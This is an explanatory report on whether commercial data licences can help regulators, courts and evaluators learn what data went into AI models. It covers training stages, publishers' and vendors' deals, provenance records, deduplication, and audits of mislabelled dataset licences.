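# Commercial data licences as a means of overseeing AI training data

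## Data licences and what an overseer needs to know about training data

A data licence is a contract in which the holder of data (the licensor) lets an AI developer (the licensee) use it on stated terms, usually for money. The licensor can be a newspaper group, a social platform, an image library or a specialist vendor. Much of the remaining training data comes from scraping, which is automated copying from websites without a negotiated agreement.

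AI developers sign data licences to get good material and face fewer lawsuits, and licensors sign them for revenue. A licence also creates documentation, and it may give one side the right to inspect the other's records or limit what the other does with the data. Regulators, courts and independent testers find it very hard to learn what data went into a commercial model. Whether licences could help them depends on how developers get their data and what these overseers want to know.

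### How data enters a model

Developers train a large language model in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open model, describes a typical order: pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. This stage uses by far the most data. Swiss research institutions trained the first version of the open model Apertus on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text, and the long-document stage increases the amount of text the model can handle at once.

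Fine-tuning uses a different kind of data, sample conversations and instructions with good answers, so that the model behaves like an assistant instead of merely continuing a text. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) gives about 16 billion tokens for this stage of training a multilingual model, compared with 250 billion for the long-document stage before it. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, so the data consists largely of problems and ways to check the solutions.

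The volume of training data is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Sixteen billion tokens is roughly a thousandth of what was used in Apertus's first pre-training, yet material of this kind largely determines how a model responds to users, and developers often pay people to produce it. An overseer with a perfect record of the pre-training data would still know nothing about the data used in later stages.

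Many products also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats retrieval as a layer with its own governance, separate from the model. Fetching an article doesn't change the model, so a licence can permit retrieval of a newspaper's articles without permitting training on them, or the reverse.

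### How developers acquire it

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 covers most of the ways developers obtain training data. The company used public datasets, including Common Crawl, a large repository of copied web pages. It licensed data commercially from rights holders and obtained further private datasets from other third parties. Its own crawler collected web pages from March 2024 to July 2026. Anthropic also trained the model on conversations from users who allowed this, on synthetic data (material that AI models generate) and on "acquired physical texts". The data totalled more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. For licences, the form requires a yes or no and the kind of content, and Anthropic answered "Yes"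 and "Text, Image" without naming any licensor.

The category of private datasets covers several kinds of transaction. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, distinguish licences for existing collections, commissions in which a developer pays experts or film-makers to create new material, and services in which a vendor's workers label or clean existing data. They also count an implicit exchange, in which a platform offers a free or cheap service and its terms of service give it rights over what users write. A platform can change those terms, as Open Terms Archive records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. From September 2025, Anthropic could train on users' chats unless they switched the setting off, whereas previously they had to switch it on.

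These routes overlap. A public dataset often consists of pages that somebody else scraped. Reddit's users granted the platform rights through its terms of service, and Reddit then licensed their posts to Google. Reddit can be called an aggregator, a company that licenses out material made by many other people. The word "licensed" describes only the last of these transactions, so an overseer can learn little from it about whether the people who made the material agreed to anything.

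In *Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing*, Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim (2022) found no form of data licence as widely accepted as open-source software licences. They expected most agreements to set out permitted and prohibited uses, and suggested that parties might also specify how the licensee gets access and when the licensor may withdraw it. These terms can apply to the original data, a cleaned version of it, a model trained on it, or that model's outputs. The law firm Reed Smith adds the usual contractual assurances, such as warranties that the supplier holds the rights it is selling or that individuals have consented to the use of their personal data. Such a warranty moves the financial risk to the party that gave it, but does not prove that the underlying fact is true.

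### Who oversees training data, and what they ask

No single body oversees AI training data. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) compared forty legal and policy documents and found that jurisdictions handle oversight quite differently. In the European Union, public authorities supervise the duties that the AI Act places on model developers. The United States has no dedicated regulator and leaves oversight mostly to federal courts. Britain's competition authority has set binding rules for how Google credits publishers in its AI search features, but these do not cover training. China supervises developers through the state and gives rights holders no way to check anything themselves. Data protection authorities also enforce privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Evaluators, the people and organisations inside or outside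 government that test a model's abilities, safety or legal compliance, have their own reasons to ask about its data.

Courts consider how a developer got its copy of a work as well as how it used that copy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), as Kochetkov recounts, a US court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Buying a book later did not excuse the earlier theft. An overseer applying that ruling would need to know where each copy came from and when the developer got it. Where the training took place can matter too. In Britain, Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there.

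Data protection authorities want to know whether the data includes personal information, and what legal basis the developer had for using it. An individual wants to know whether their own details are included. Evaluators need to know whether the data contains test questions, because a model trained on them may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. They also need to know whether it contains hazardous material, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, because this affects what a model could help a malicious user do. Other questions concern how well the data represents the people a system will serve, and how the workers who labelled it were paid and treated.

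### Five levels of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly critical of current disclosure laws, uses five levels to classify how much a developer would have to reveal to answer each of these questions.

Dataset information (level 1a) covers the dataset's size, types of source and filtering, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. Supply-chain information (1b) covers where the data came from, including vendors, consent, labour conditions, licences and the contracts themselves. Membership access (2a) lets an overseer check whether a particular document is in the training set. Subset access (2b) gives access to part of the data, and full access (2c) to all of it. Most of the table below follows Shen and colleagues, but they have no entry for hazardous material, so the last row extends their reasoning to it.

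| Question | Lowest level that answers it | What it takes to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer obtain the data lawfully and hold the licences it needed? | Supply-chain information (1b) | Hard to confirm for the whole training set; regulators may depend on complaints from owners |
| Is a particular work in the data? | Membership access (2a) | The training data itself |
| Is there personal information in the data? | Dataset and supply-chain information (1a, 1b) | The training data, or complaints that the model reveals such information |
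| Is a particular person in the data? | Membership access (2a) | The person can test what the model reveals, but cannot rule out use |
| Did the developer remove test questions? | Dataset information (1a) | The model's behaviour may expose large omissions |
| Is a particular test question in the data? | Membership access (2a) | The training data; scores on the test give hints |
| Does the data represent a given population? | A large random sample (2b) or full access (2c) | Assurance that the sample is random and genuine |
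| Did data workers receive fair treatment? | Supply-chain information (1b) | Complaints |
| Does the data contain hazardous material? | 1a for a statement that the developer filtered it; 2a for a known document; 2c to show that there is none | The training data and someone qualified to recognise the material |

The right-hand column is discouraging because, although a developer can answer several of these questions in a sentence, confirming the answer usually takes a higher level of access. For example, suppose one document in a million is hazardous, so that a collection of several billion documents contains several thousand of them. A random sample of 10,000 documents would contain none about 99 times in 100. A sample can therefore show the general character of a collection, but it is a poor way to find something rare.

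The levels are also not fully cumulative. Shen and colleagues note that full access also provides dataset information, membership answers and samples, but they do not list supply-chain information. This omission makes sense because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, nobody can establish the legal status of data by inspecting the data alone. A file of a novel looks the same whether the developer bought it or took it from a pirate site. Even full access to the training set therefore cannot replace contracts and receipts as evidence of lawful origin.

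Commercial licensing may help an overseer learn where training data came from, but it may also make public access to the data itself less likely. Apertus comes close to full public access, since Xu and colleagues publish a list from which anyone can download and audit the datasets behind it. They could do so because they trained only on openly available data and excluded material under restrictive licences. A developer that has paid for a private archive will seldom be free to publish it, which leaves confidential inspection as the practical alternative.

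### The proposal as three claims

Advocates of negotiated data licences usually favour them for reasons other than oversight. *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing*, on the OECD's AI policy site, starts from the declining quality of the open web and the legal pressure on scraping. Those who propose using licences for oversight claim that they also create provenance records, audit rights and enforceable restrictions on use. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right, and all three face the same legal obstacle.

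A contract binds only those who agreed to it, because its force comes from their consent. For the same reason, normally only the parties can enforce it, and an outsider who would benefit from a clause can do so only if the parties or a statute provide for that.

Contracts can still help prepare for oversight. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) advises organisations that buy AI systems to include clauses on data provenance, audit rights, record retention and cooperation with regulators, but warns that a contract cannot change the roles the Act assigns. The same clauses would make sense in a data licence. They would create records that an authority could request, though its power to request them would have to come from outside the licence.

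Licensing is said to create a provenance record, which shows who made the data, how the supplier obtained it and on what terms. This record would help an outsider only if it covered individual items, because a contract for "the archive" of a publisher cannot show whether a particular article entered a particular model. The licensor would need to know where its own material came from, which an aggregator may not. The developer would have to keep an ingestion record of which items entered the training set, when, from where and on what legal basis, and link it to the licence. An outsider would also need the right to see that record. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* states that the company undertakes "due diligence on the data that we license". That may well be true, but a reader cannot tell what the company checked or what it found. Even an excellent record of licensed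 items can show only that an item is in the training set, not that it is absent, since the item may have arrived by another route.

Audit rights are said to let a licensor, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the developer's records or systems. The contract would have to grant this right and extend it to training data and training runs, as a right to check royalty payments reveals little about either. The licensor would have to use the right, at its own expense and at some risk to its relationship with a valuable customer. An overseer would then learn the result only if confidentiality terms allowed the licensor to pass it on, or if a law compelled disclosure. Even then, the audit may not cover the data that concerns the overseer. A music publisher's auditor, for example, would search for songs and have no reason to search for virology material.

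In principle, a licensor can forbid certain uses of its data and sue a developer who ignores the ban. This helps outsiders when the licensor's interests match theirs. A ban on producing substitutes for the licensor's articles, for example, protects the licensor's sales but does not help a person whose medical history appears in the text. The licensor must also be able to detect a breach, afford a lawsuit and obtain a remedy that affects the model as well as the stored files. Participants in *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance with disability communities, doubted that they could monitor or enforce licence terms at all, though the study still treats licensing as a workable tool for groups with few resources.

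Control of the finished model is even harder to secure. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes a dataset that the Serpentine gallery in London built with 15 British choirs specifically to train AI. The project had a data steward and legal advice, and the choirs consented to the training, but they have no say in who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

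## How much training data the existing deals cover

A data licence can create records, audit rights or restrictions only for the data it covers. Developers do not publish the share of their training data that they license, so outsiders have to estimate it from announcements, company filings and press reports. These usually identify the buyer and seller but seldom give the amount of data, and they often leave unclear whether the buyer may train on it.

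### Counts of public deals

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) compiles 73 publicly disclosed deals, most of them from 2023 to 2025, to argue that the data market pays aggregators and leaves out the people who make the material. News accounts for 26 of the deals, images for 16, academic publishing for 15 and user-generated content, such as forum posts, for 14. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 deals, Google in six and Perplexity in three. The buyer is unnamed in eight.

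Jia and colleagues found no public price for 57 of the 73 deals. The other 16 add up to $677.3 million, a rough total because it includes all five years of News Corp's $250 million agreement with OpenAI but only one year of the $60 million that Google pays Reddit annually. Six deals mention sharing revenue with creators, among them Adobe's with contributors to its stock library and ElevenLabs' with voice actors. Of the six, only HarperCollins's has a published amount, $2,500 a book. Revenue sharing matters to an overseer because a company that owes money for each work has a reason to track individual works. Jia and colleagues point out that a one-off payment removes that reason.

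Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits rather than contracts, including the one *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, and several others have an unclear status. One entry is Pinterest's use of its own users' images under its terms of service. The authors warn that their list misses private deals and leans towards large, English-language and American ones. The list has no column for the volume of data or for how the buyer may use it, so nobody can calculate coverage from it.

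Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's content licensing business, keeps a more recent list. His newsletter issue *AI Content Licensing Deals* (Media and the Machine, 2026) lists 91 public deals as of June 2026, including 48 for news, 16 for music and audio, and 12 for images and video. By September he had counted 99. Kelly quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean between 4,500 and 9,100 private deals. Anthropic's case is firmer evidence that the public lists are incomplete, because Kelly found no deal that the company had disclosed, yet its EU summary confirms that it has licensed data.

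### From training to retrieval

Many of the newer deals are mainly for retrieval. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), which reports an interview with Kelly, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50% of deals. The real decline may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a deal can include training without emphasising it.

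Kelly also counted two deals for attribution or live access to content in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. In June he projected 34 for 2026, out of 36 deals in all. Some of these will also include training. Tobitt (2026) writes in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that agreements in the news business commonly include the use of articles as reference points for users' queries.

Several schemes now pay publishers only when an AI product uses their work in an answer. Google is testing one that pays when content "significantly" contributes to a response in its AI search features or Gemini assistant (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Participants see a monthly earnings figure but no detailed explanation of how Google calculates it. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which licenses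 the work of many publishers together. Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use the content in its AI search engine, Scout, and the collective divides the money according to use (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

Payment by use suits retrieval better than training because a retrieval system can log each document it fetches. The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that no current technology can reliably trace which works influenced a trained model's output, so a collective could not pay for training in proportion to use. Even for retrieval, the measurement is imperfect. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites research in which only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers, and notes that the uncited pages still shape what it writes.

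*The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025) also argues that several of the older deals generally counted as training licences are more about reliable access to a feed, or about retrieval, than about permission to train. Its example is Reddit, which does not own the copyright in its users' posts and so could never have sued a developer for infringing it.

Observers disagree about whether the market is still growing. In June Kelly wrote that licensing was accelerating, and his count rose by eight over the next three months or so. In October Pachal thought that large agreements were slowing down. One publishing executive had said that talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and a media consultant considered the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. Both accounts could be accurate, because companies often announce a deal long after they start negotiating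 it. Market growth is of limited importance to an overseer of training data, because new retrieval deals, however many, would document nothing about what a model was trained on.

### What recent deals permit

The rights granted in a "content deal" can vary widely, but press coverage often doesn't distinguish between them. News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, has signed agreements with two developers that show this variation and are among the better documented.

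Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* lists News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI among those that include training. The deal excluded News Corp's book publisher, HarperCollins, and its database Factiva, which draws on about 30,000 sources. An overseer who knew only that OpenAI had licensed "News Corp content" would wrongly assume that the licence covered both.

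In March 2026 News Corp signed an AI content licensing deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year for at least three years. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta may retrieve new information for users of its AI products and train on other content, such as story archives. Both companies confirmed the deal to TheWrap (*News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*), but the account of how Meta may use the content comes from unnamed people familiar with the deal. Anyone checking compliance would need to know when a new article becomes archive material.

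Meta's agreement with the broadcaster Newsmax is harder to classify. Newsmax (2026) announced that Meta could draw on its current and archived reporting "to support AI queries". MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026) adds that Meta will be able to train its AI search and discovery tools. This could mean training a language model on the articles, or only tuning the software that finds them. People Inc., a magazine publisher, has disclosed slightly more. In Digiday's *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*, the publisher's chief innovation officer described its OpenAI and Meta deals as giving full access to everything within their scope, with "some amount of training" included, but he did not say how much.

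Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, has also licensed content to Meta in a multi-year deal. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported on 30 November 2026 that the company's departing chief executive had disclosed the deal at an internal meeting. It is not clear whether Meta may train on the magazines, retrieve from them, or both. A consultant quoted by Davies thought product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features, which would suggest retrieval, but he was describing possible uses of the content, not the contract's terms. Davies adds that Meta's publisher partners have disclosed little about how their deals work.

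Some contracts cover web content without a licence negotiated with its owner. Companies such as Exa and Parallel crawl the web and sell access to the results, often to AI developers. A developer that buys from them has a contract, but Pachal writes that, according to Roberts of People Inc., these companies take the content for free. Meta's new standard terms of October 2026, for businesses that use its platforms, permitted it to scrape websites "associated with" their accounts. Publishers objected that they would have to accept the terms or lose access to Meta's audience. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* that Meta removed the word "train" after protests and postponed the start date to 20 November. An overseer who counted both kinds of contract as licences would overstate how much material the owners had knowingly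 agreed to supply.

### Data made to order

Developers also buy data that vendors produce for them, though publishers' deals attract most of the press coverage. One vendor, Mercor, finds specialists to create material for fine-tuning and for training on human feedback. Buyers usually pay an hourly rate for the expert plus a margin for the company that coordinates and checks the work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put Mercor's annual revenue at about $450 million in 2025. Another vendor, Scale AI, pays crowd workers to label and organise data. A 49% stake in Scale AI sold for $14.3 billion in 2025.

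Mercor's revenue for one year was therefore about two-thirds of the $677.3 million that Jia and colleagues could find for all the deals they list. The comparison is loose, because Mercor passes some of its revenue on to the experts and most of the listed deals have no public price. Still, it suggests that a list of publishers' licences leaves out a large part of what developers spend on data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also observe that developers pay premium prices for carefully selected data in the later stages of training.

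The division between vendors and publishers is not sharp. Chegg, a homework-help company, earned $11 million in the first half of 2025 by giving AI developers access to expert-written question-and-answer pairs. The pairs already existed, so Chegg was licensing an archive, but one in much the same form as fine-tuning data. The head of the data provider Troveo described a more unusual deal to Kelly, in which an AI company paid him for a database of dog barks.

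Made-to-order data should be the easiest kind to document. Because it is commissioned, every item reaches the developer under a contract, and a vendor that pays experts by the hour should know who they are. If a specialist writes chemistry problems with worked solutions, the vendor's records could show who wrote them, what the instructions were and which model developer received them. An evaluator who wanted to know why a model had become good at chemistry might learn more from those records than from a list of licensed newspapers.

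Vendors may not keep such records, or may not keep them for long. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give Mercor's revenue and note that contributors are paid and that several laboratories are customers, but they list no individual contracts. Jia and colleagues do not list Mercor. The data that may matter most to a model's abilities is under contract, but these contracts are even less visible than those of the publishers. They also don't cover training material that the developer's own staff or models produce.

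### A news archive as a share of the whole

If a hypothetical publisher licensed ten million articles averaging 800 words, the licence would cover 8 billion words, or about 10.7 billion tokens if a token is three-quarters of an English word. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to Sag, the same number used to train the first version of Apertus.

| Illustrative case | Licensed tokens | Share |
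|---|---|---|
| One archive, read once in a 15-trillion-token corpus | 10.7 billion | 0.07% |
| The same archive, read four times | 42.7 billion | 0.28% |
| 24 archives of this size, each read once | 256 billion | 1.7% |
| One archive in a late training stage of 250 billion tokens | 10.7 billion | 4.3% |

The third case uses the number of public deals that Kelly attributes to OpenAI and assumes that each supplied ten million articles for training. Few publishers have that many, although a platform like Reddit may have far more text. With a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, the first three percentages would halve.

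Sag uses a similar calculation to argue that developers could not train the most advanced language models on licensed and public-domain material alone. By his estimate, *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write 15 trillion tokens. He also argues that owners of large collections are worth negotiating with but do not have enough text, while the millions of people who wrote the rest each contribute too little to justify the cost of a contract. His arithmetic is convincing for text, but images may be different. The stock library Freepik licensed about 200 million images to AI companies for roughly $6 million, and that number is substantial even compared with the billion or more images that Anthropic used.

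A source's share of tokens can understate its influence on a model, because developers do not always train on every document once, in random order. They may repeat material that they consider good. Each repetition adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) towards predicting that text, although the benefit shrinks with each pass. They may also save good material for mid-training or later, where it forms a larger part of a smaller mixture, as in the last row of the table, and less training follows that could overwrite what the model learned from it. A licensed archive is a natural candidate for both, because the developer has paid for it and it is usually cleaner than scraped pages. Without knowing how often and when a developer used the archive, an overseer cannot tell whether 0.07% understates its influence slightly or by a factor of sixty or more.

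How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. If the question is whether a developer obtained its data lawfully, each work counts once, however often it is repeated in training, and contracts would leave most of the corpus unexplained. Someone investigating a particular ability may need only a small part of the data. The 15 academic deals in Jia and colleagues' list include licences from Wiley and Taylor & Francis, which publish scientific research. A set of microbiology journals would be a tiny share of the tokens, but it could contain much of the material that a biosecurity evaluator wants to know about.

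## Provenance records in licensed and in scraped data

A biosecurity evaluator who wants to know which microbiology articles went into a model needs more than the name of the publisher that licensed them. The licensor and the developer each handle the articles several times after the contract is signed and before the training run, and they might not record every step. Very few complete data licences are public. Some of the best evidence of what developers record comes from lawsuits, because courts can make companies hand over internal documents.

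### From the contract to the training run

A licence usually identifies the material in a schedule of works, a list attached to the contract. The licensor can list every article separately or name only a collection and a range of dates. Naming a collection takes less work and can bring new articles under the licence automatically, but nobody can later use such a schedule to check whether the licence covered a particular article. The licensor also gives a warranty of title, a promise that it holds the rights it is granting, which may be a single sentence covering the whole archive. The evidence for that promise is in the licensor's agreements with writers, photographers and news agencies, which the developer may never see.

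The licensor then delivers the files. A delivery manifest lists what it sent and when, and may include a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters that software calculates from the file's contents. Either party can later use the hashes to show which version the licensor delivered, because identical files have the same hash and changing even a comma produces a different one. (Cryptographic commitments to a whole dataset build on the same idea.) A contract that ties payment to delivery will probably require a manifest, but whether the manifest includes hashes depends more on good engineering practice than on the contract.

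From this point the developer writes the records, mostly for its own purposes, such as working out why one model turned out better than another. Its ingestion record should link each file to the licence that covers it. A licensor has a reason to require this in the contract if it earns a fee for each work or wants the developer to delete its material when the contract ends.

| Step | Record | Who writes it | What normally requires it |
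|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule of works | Individual titles, or only the name of a collection | Licensor | Contract |
| Warranty of title | Promise that the licensor holds the rights | Licensor | Contract |
| Delivery | List of files and dates, perhaps with hashes | Licensor; the developer confirms receipt | Contract for the list, good engineering for the hashes |
| Ingestion | Source, date and legal basis of each item | Developer | Good engineering, unless the contract demands it |
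| Filtering | Rules used and, ideally, the items each rule removed | Developer | Good engineering |
| Removal of duplicates | Groups of matching items and the copy kept | Developer | Good engineering |
| Mixing | Share of each source and number of repetitions | Developer | Good engineering |
| Training run | Version of the mixture and the order in which the model processed it | Developer | Good engineering |

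The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic* describes how Anthropic prepared books for training. Its engineers copied selected books from a central library into a training set, removed headers, footers and page numbers, and could delete duplicates at the same stage. Anthropic then converted the cleaned text into tokens, which it copied so many times during training that it considered even an estimate impractical. Every conversion creates a new file with a new hash, so the hashes on a delivery manifest stop matching the material as soon as the developer cleans it. An overseer can follow an article further only if the developer recorded which new file came from which old one.

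Filtering can also leave a gap in the provenance record. A developer may remove articles because they are badly formatted, contain personal details or describe dangerous procedures. If it records only its filtering rules, an outsider would have to run the same software on the same files to learn what it removed. A list of removed items could be the most useful record for the biosecurity evaluator.

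Developers then mix their data, so what a developer holds can differ from what a given model was trained on. Anthropic's engineers tested different selections of books, and the company trained two of its models on different subsets of the books it had scanned, each only a fraction of the total. A book's presence in the library therefore didn't show that any particular model had trained on it. Anthropic did have a spreadsheet that could help show this, because it listed the composition of the mixtures for various models. It gave the spreadsheet to the authors who were suing it, then took it back, and the dispute over it was unresolved when the judge ruled in June 2025. The spreadsheet was a product of good engineering practice, and outsiders learned of it only through the lawsuit.

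Other developers may keep fewer provenance records. Jia and colleagues write that AI developers have not widely adopted lineage tracking, the logging of where data came from and how it was used, and that existing tools require people to enter this information by hand. They propose building lineage tracking into training software that developers already use, such as PyTorch, but expect difficulties with the size of the log and with developers' reluctance to reveal their methods.

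Size should not be a serious obstacle to keeping a plain record of which items a model trained on. If 15 trillion tokens come in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there are 15 billion documents. At 100 bytes per document, the record would take up 1.5 terabytes, compared with around 60 terabytes for the text itself at four bytes a token. Jia and colleagues have in mind a more ambitious record of how each source affected the model, so that the source's creator can be paid accordingly, but an overseer who only wants to know what the model trained on needs much less detail.

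### How removing duplicates distorts the record

Developers remove duplicates to save computing time and to stop a model from memorising text that appears too often in its training data. A news article may exist in a dozen copies, on the publisher's site and on other sites that republished it. If a developer scraped one of these copies before licensing the publisher's archive, its software must keep one copy and discard the other.

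Suppose a publisher delivers 1,000,000 articles under a licence. The developer checks the rights to each one and rejects 50,000, perhaps agency reports that the publisher had no right to pass on. Of the remaining 950,000, 200,000 match copies that the developer has already scraped, and its deduplication software drops the licensed versions. The record of licensed data now shows 750,000 articles, although the model trains on the text of 950,000. An overseer who relied on that record would miss about a fifth of the publisher's articles in the training data.

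Even 950,000 may be too low a count of the publisher's articles in the training data. The title check removed the publisher's copies of the 50,000 rejected articles, whose rights are the most doubtful, but not copies scraped from elsewhere. If the rejected articles were scraped at the same rate as the rest, roughly 10,500 of them remain in the training data.

The software could just as easily keep the licensed versions. The record would then show all 950,000 articles, but the developer might lose the evidence that it had scraped 200,000 of them before paying for any. A better method is to keep one copy of the text and a list of every source that supplied it. The software has to find the matches anyway, so saving them takes little extra work. The list would also help when a licence expires, because a developer that deleted only the licensed files would still have scraped copies of 200,000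 articles to use in its next model.

Matching can also produce errors. A scraped page usually includes menus and advertisements, so its hash differs from that of the publisher's clean file. Developers therefore also look for documents that share most of their wording, and someone has to set the threshold for a match. If the threshold is low, the software may treat a corrected article as a duplicate of the uncorrected one and discard the corrected version.

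### Suppliers that do not know what they are selling

A developer can check who owns each item only if it knows who made it. Jia and colleagues find that aggregators often remove information about creators when they sell data. The developer must then rely on the aggregator's warranty, and the aggregator may know little more than what its contributors told it.

Adobe's image generator Firefly shows how this can happen without anyone obviously breaking a contract. Adobe presented Firefly as "commercially safe" because it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images, whereas competitors such as Midjourney had scraped images from the web. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* reported that the training data also included AI-generated images, some of them from those competitors.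 AI-generated images made up about 5% of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock and offered them for sale like any others. Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that Adobe paid bonuses to people whose work it used for training, including those who had submitted AI-generated images. According to MarketBeat's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Reportedly Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* (2024), contributors had to declare that they had used AI, but not which generator. Adobe could therefore have excluded all AI-generated images, but it could not have used the labels to identify the ones from Midjourney or the photographs that Midjourney was trained on.

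Adobe replied that every image submitted to the library is moderated to keep out copyrighted content, trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names. Moderators can spot a recognisable character in an image, but they cannot see what the image's generator was trained on. The copyright scholar Rebecca Tushnet, whom the Berkman Klein Center quotes in *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), thought that training on these images probably did not make Firefly less commercially safe. She added that Adobe had no duty to disclose its training data as long as it did not mislead consumers. The case is more troubling for provenance, because Adobe ran both the library and the model and so had better access to the records than an outside licensee would. A developer that licensed images from a stock library might not even learn that some of them were AI-generated.

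In other cases, the supplier had no rights to grant. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books copied from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which programmers use to let anyone reuse their code. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of "license laundering", in which the legal terms attached to data disappear or change as people pass it on. Several developers had already trained models on Books3 when a Danish rights holders' group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

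### Audits of public datasets

Books3 carried a public licence rather than a contract negotiated between a publisher and a developer. With a public licence, the creator of a dataset attaches standard terms to it, such as the MIT licence or one from Creative Commons, and anyone may use the data on those terms. Researchers can inspect both the data and the terms, so there is far more evidence about errors in public licences than in commercial ones.

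In the best-known audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. They gathered the licence information shown in the accompanying papers and on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code, models and data. They then looked for terms that the creators had attached to the data itself, because a licence beside a dataset often covers only the code. More than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed on the hosting sites, and error rates exceeded 50%. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences they analysed belonged in a different category from the one shown, and the site's label was often more permissive than the creator had intended.

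The team traced the datasets back to their creators and reduced the share without a specified licence from over 72% to 30%. Many creators had therefore stated their terms, which suggests that much of the problem arose when other people copied and repackaged the data without passing those terms on. The result is now dated, however, and covers fine-tuning datasets, not the huge text collections used in pre-training.

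More recent audits have found similar problems. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any use but require anyone who redistributes the material to include the licence text and a copyright notice. The full text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice. Among the applications in the same study, 74.2% had both. Software developers have followed these conventions for decades and have tools to check them, so the poor results for datasets are probably due more to habit than to technical difficulty.

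*Don't Trust the Label* follows 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model and then to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, 88.8% of the chains still led to a model that did, so a user would see terms that looked settled but had no basis in a declared dataset licence. In every category of licence that imposes real obligations, fewer than 7% of the chains preserved the licence to the end, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. For example, the terms of the image dataset wukong100m prohibit commercial use and derivative works, but none of the 89 models trained on it kept those restrictions.

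These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Jewitt and colleagues count chains, not datasets, so a popular dataset counts once for every model and application that depends on it. A tenth of the datasets without a licence accounted for almost nine-tenths of the cases in which a model acquired a licence anyway. The team also tracked labels, not the underlying legal rights. They could include only models whose makers declared their training data, which are about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

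None of these audits covers a commercial deal. A publisher that sells its own archive may keep much better records than a volunteer who uploads a dataset, and has a financial reason to do so. But a vendor that assembles its product partly from public datasets could pass on the same errors in data it has warranted. Outsiders cannot measure how often this happens because the contracts and the data are private.

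### What scraping records

Scraped data has provenance, although advocates of licensing sometimes suggest otherwise. A crawler has to know the address of every page it copies, and it normally stores the date as well. Common Crawl has published its copies of web pages since 2008, and many open training sets derive from them. Anyone can search these collections without asking the developer or the website for permission.

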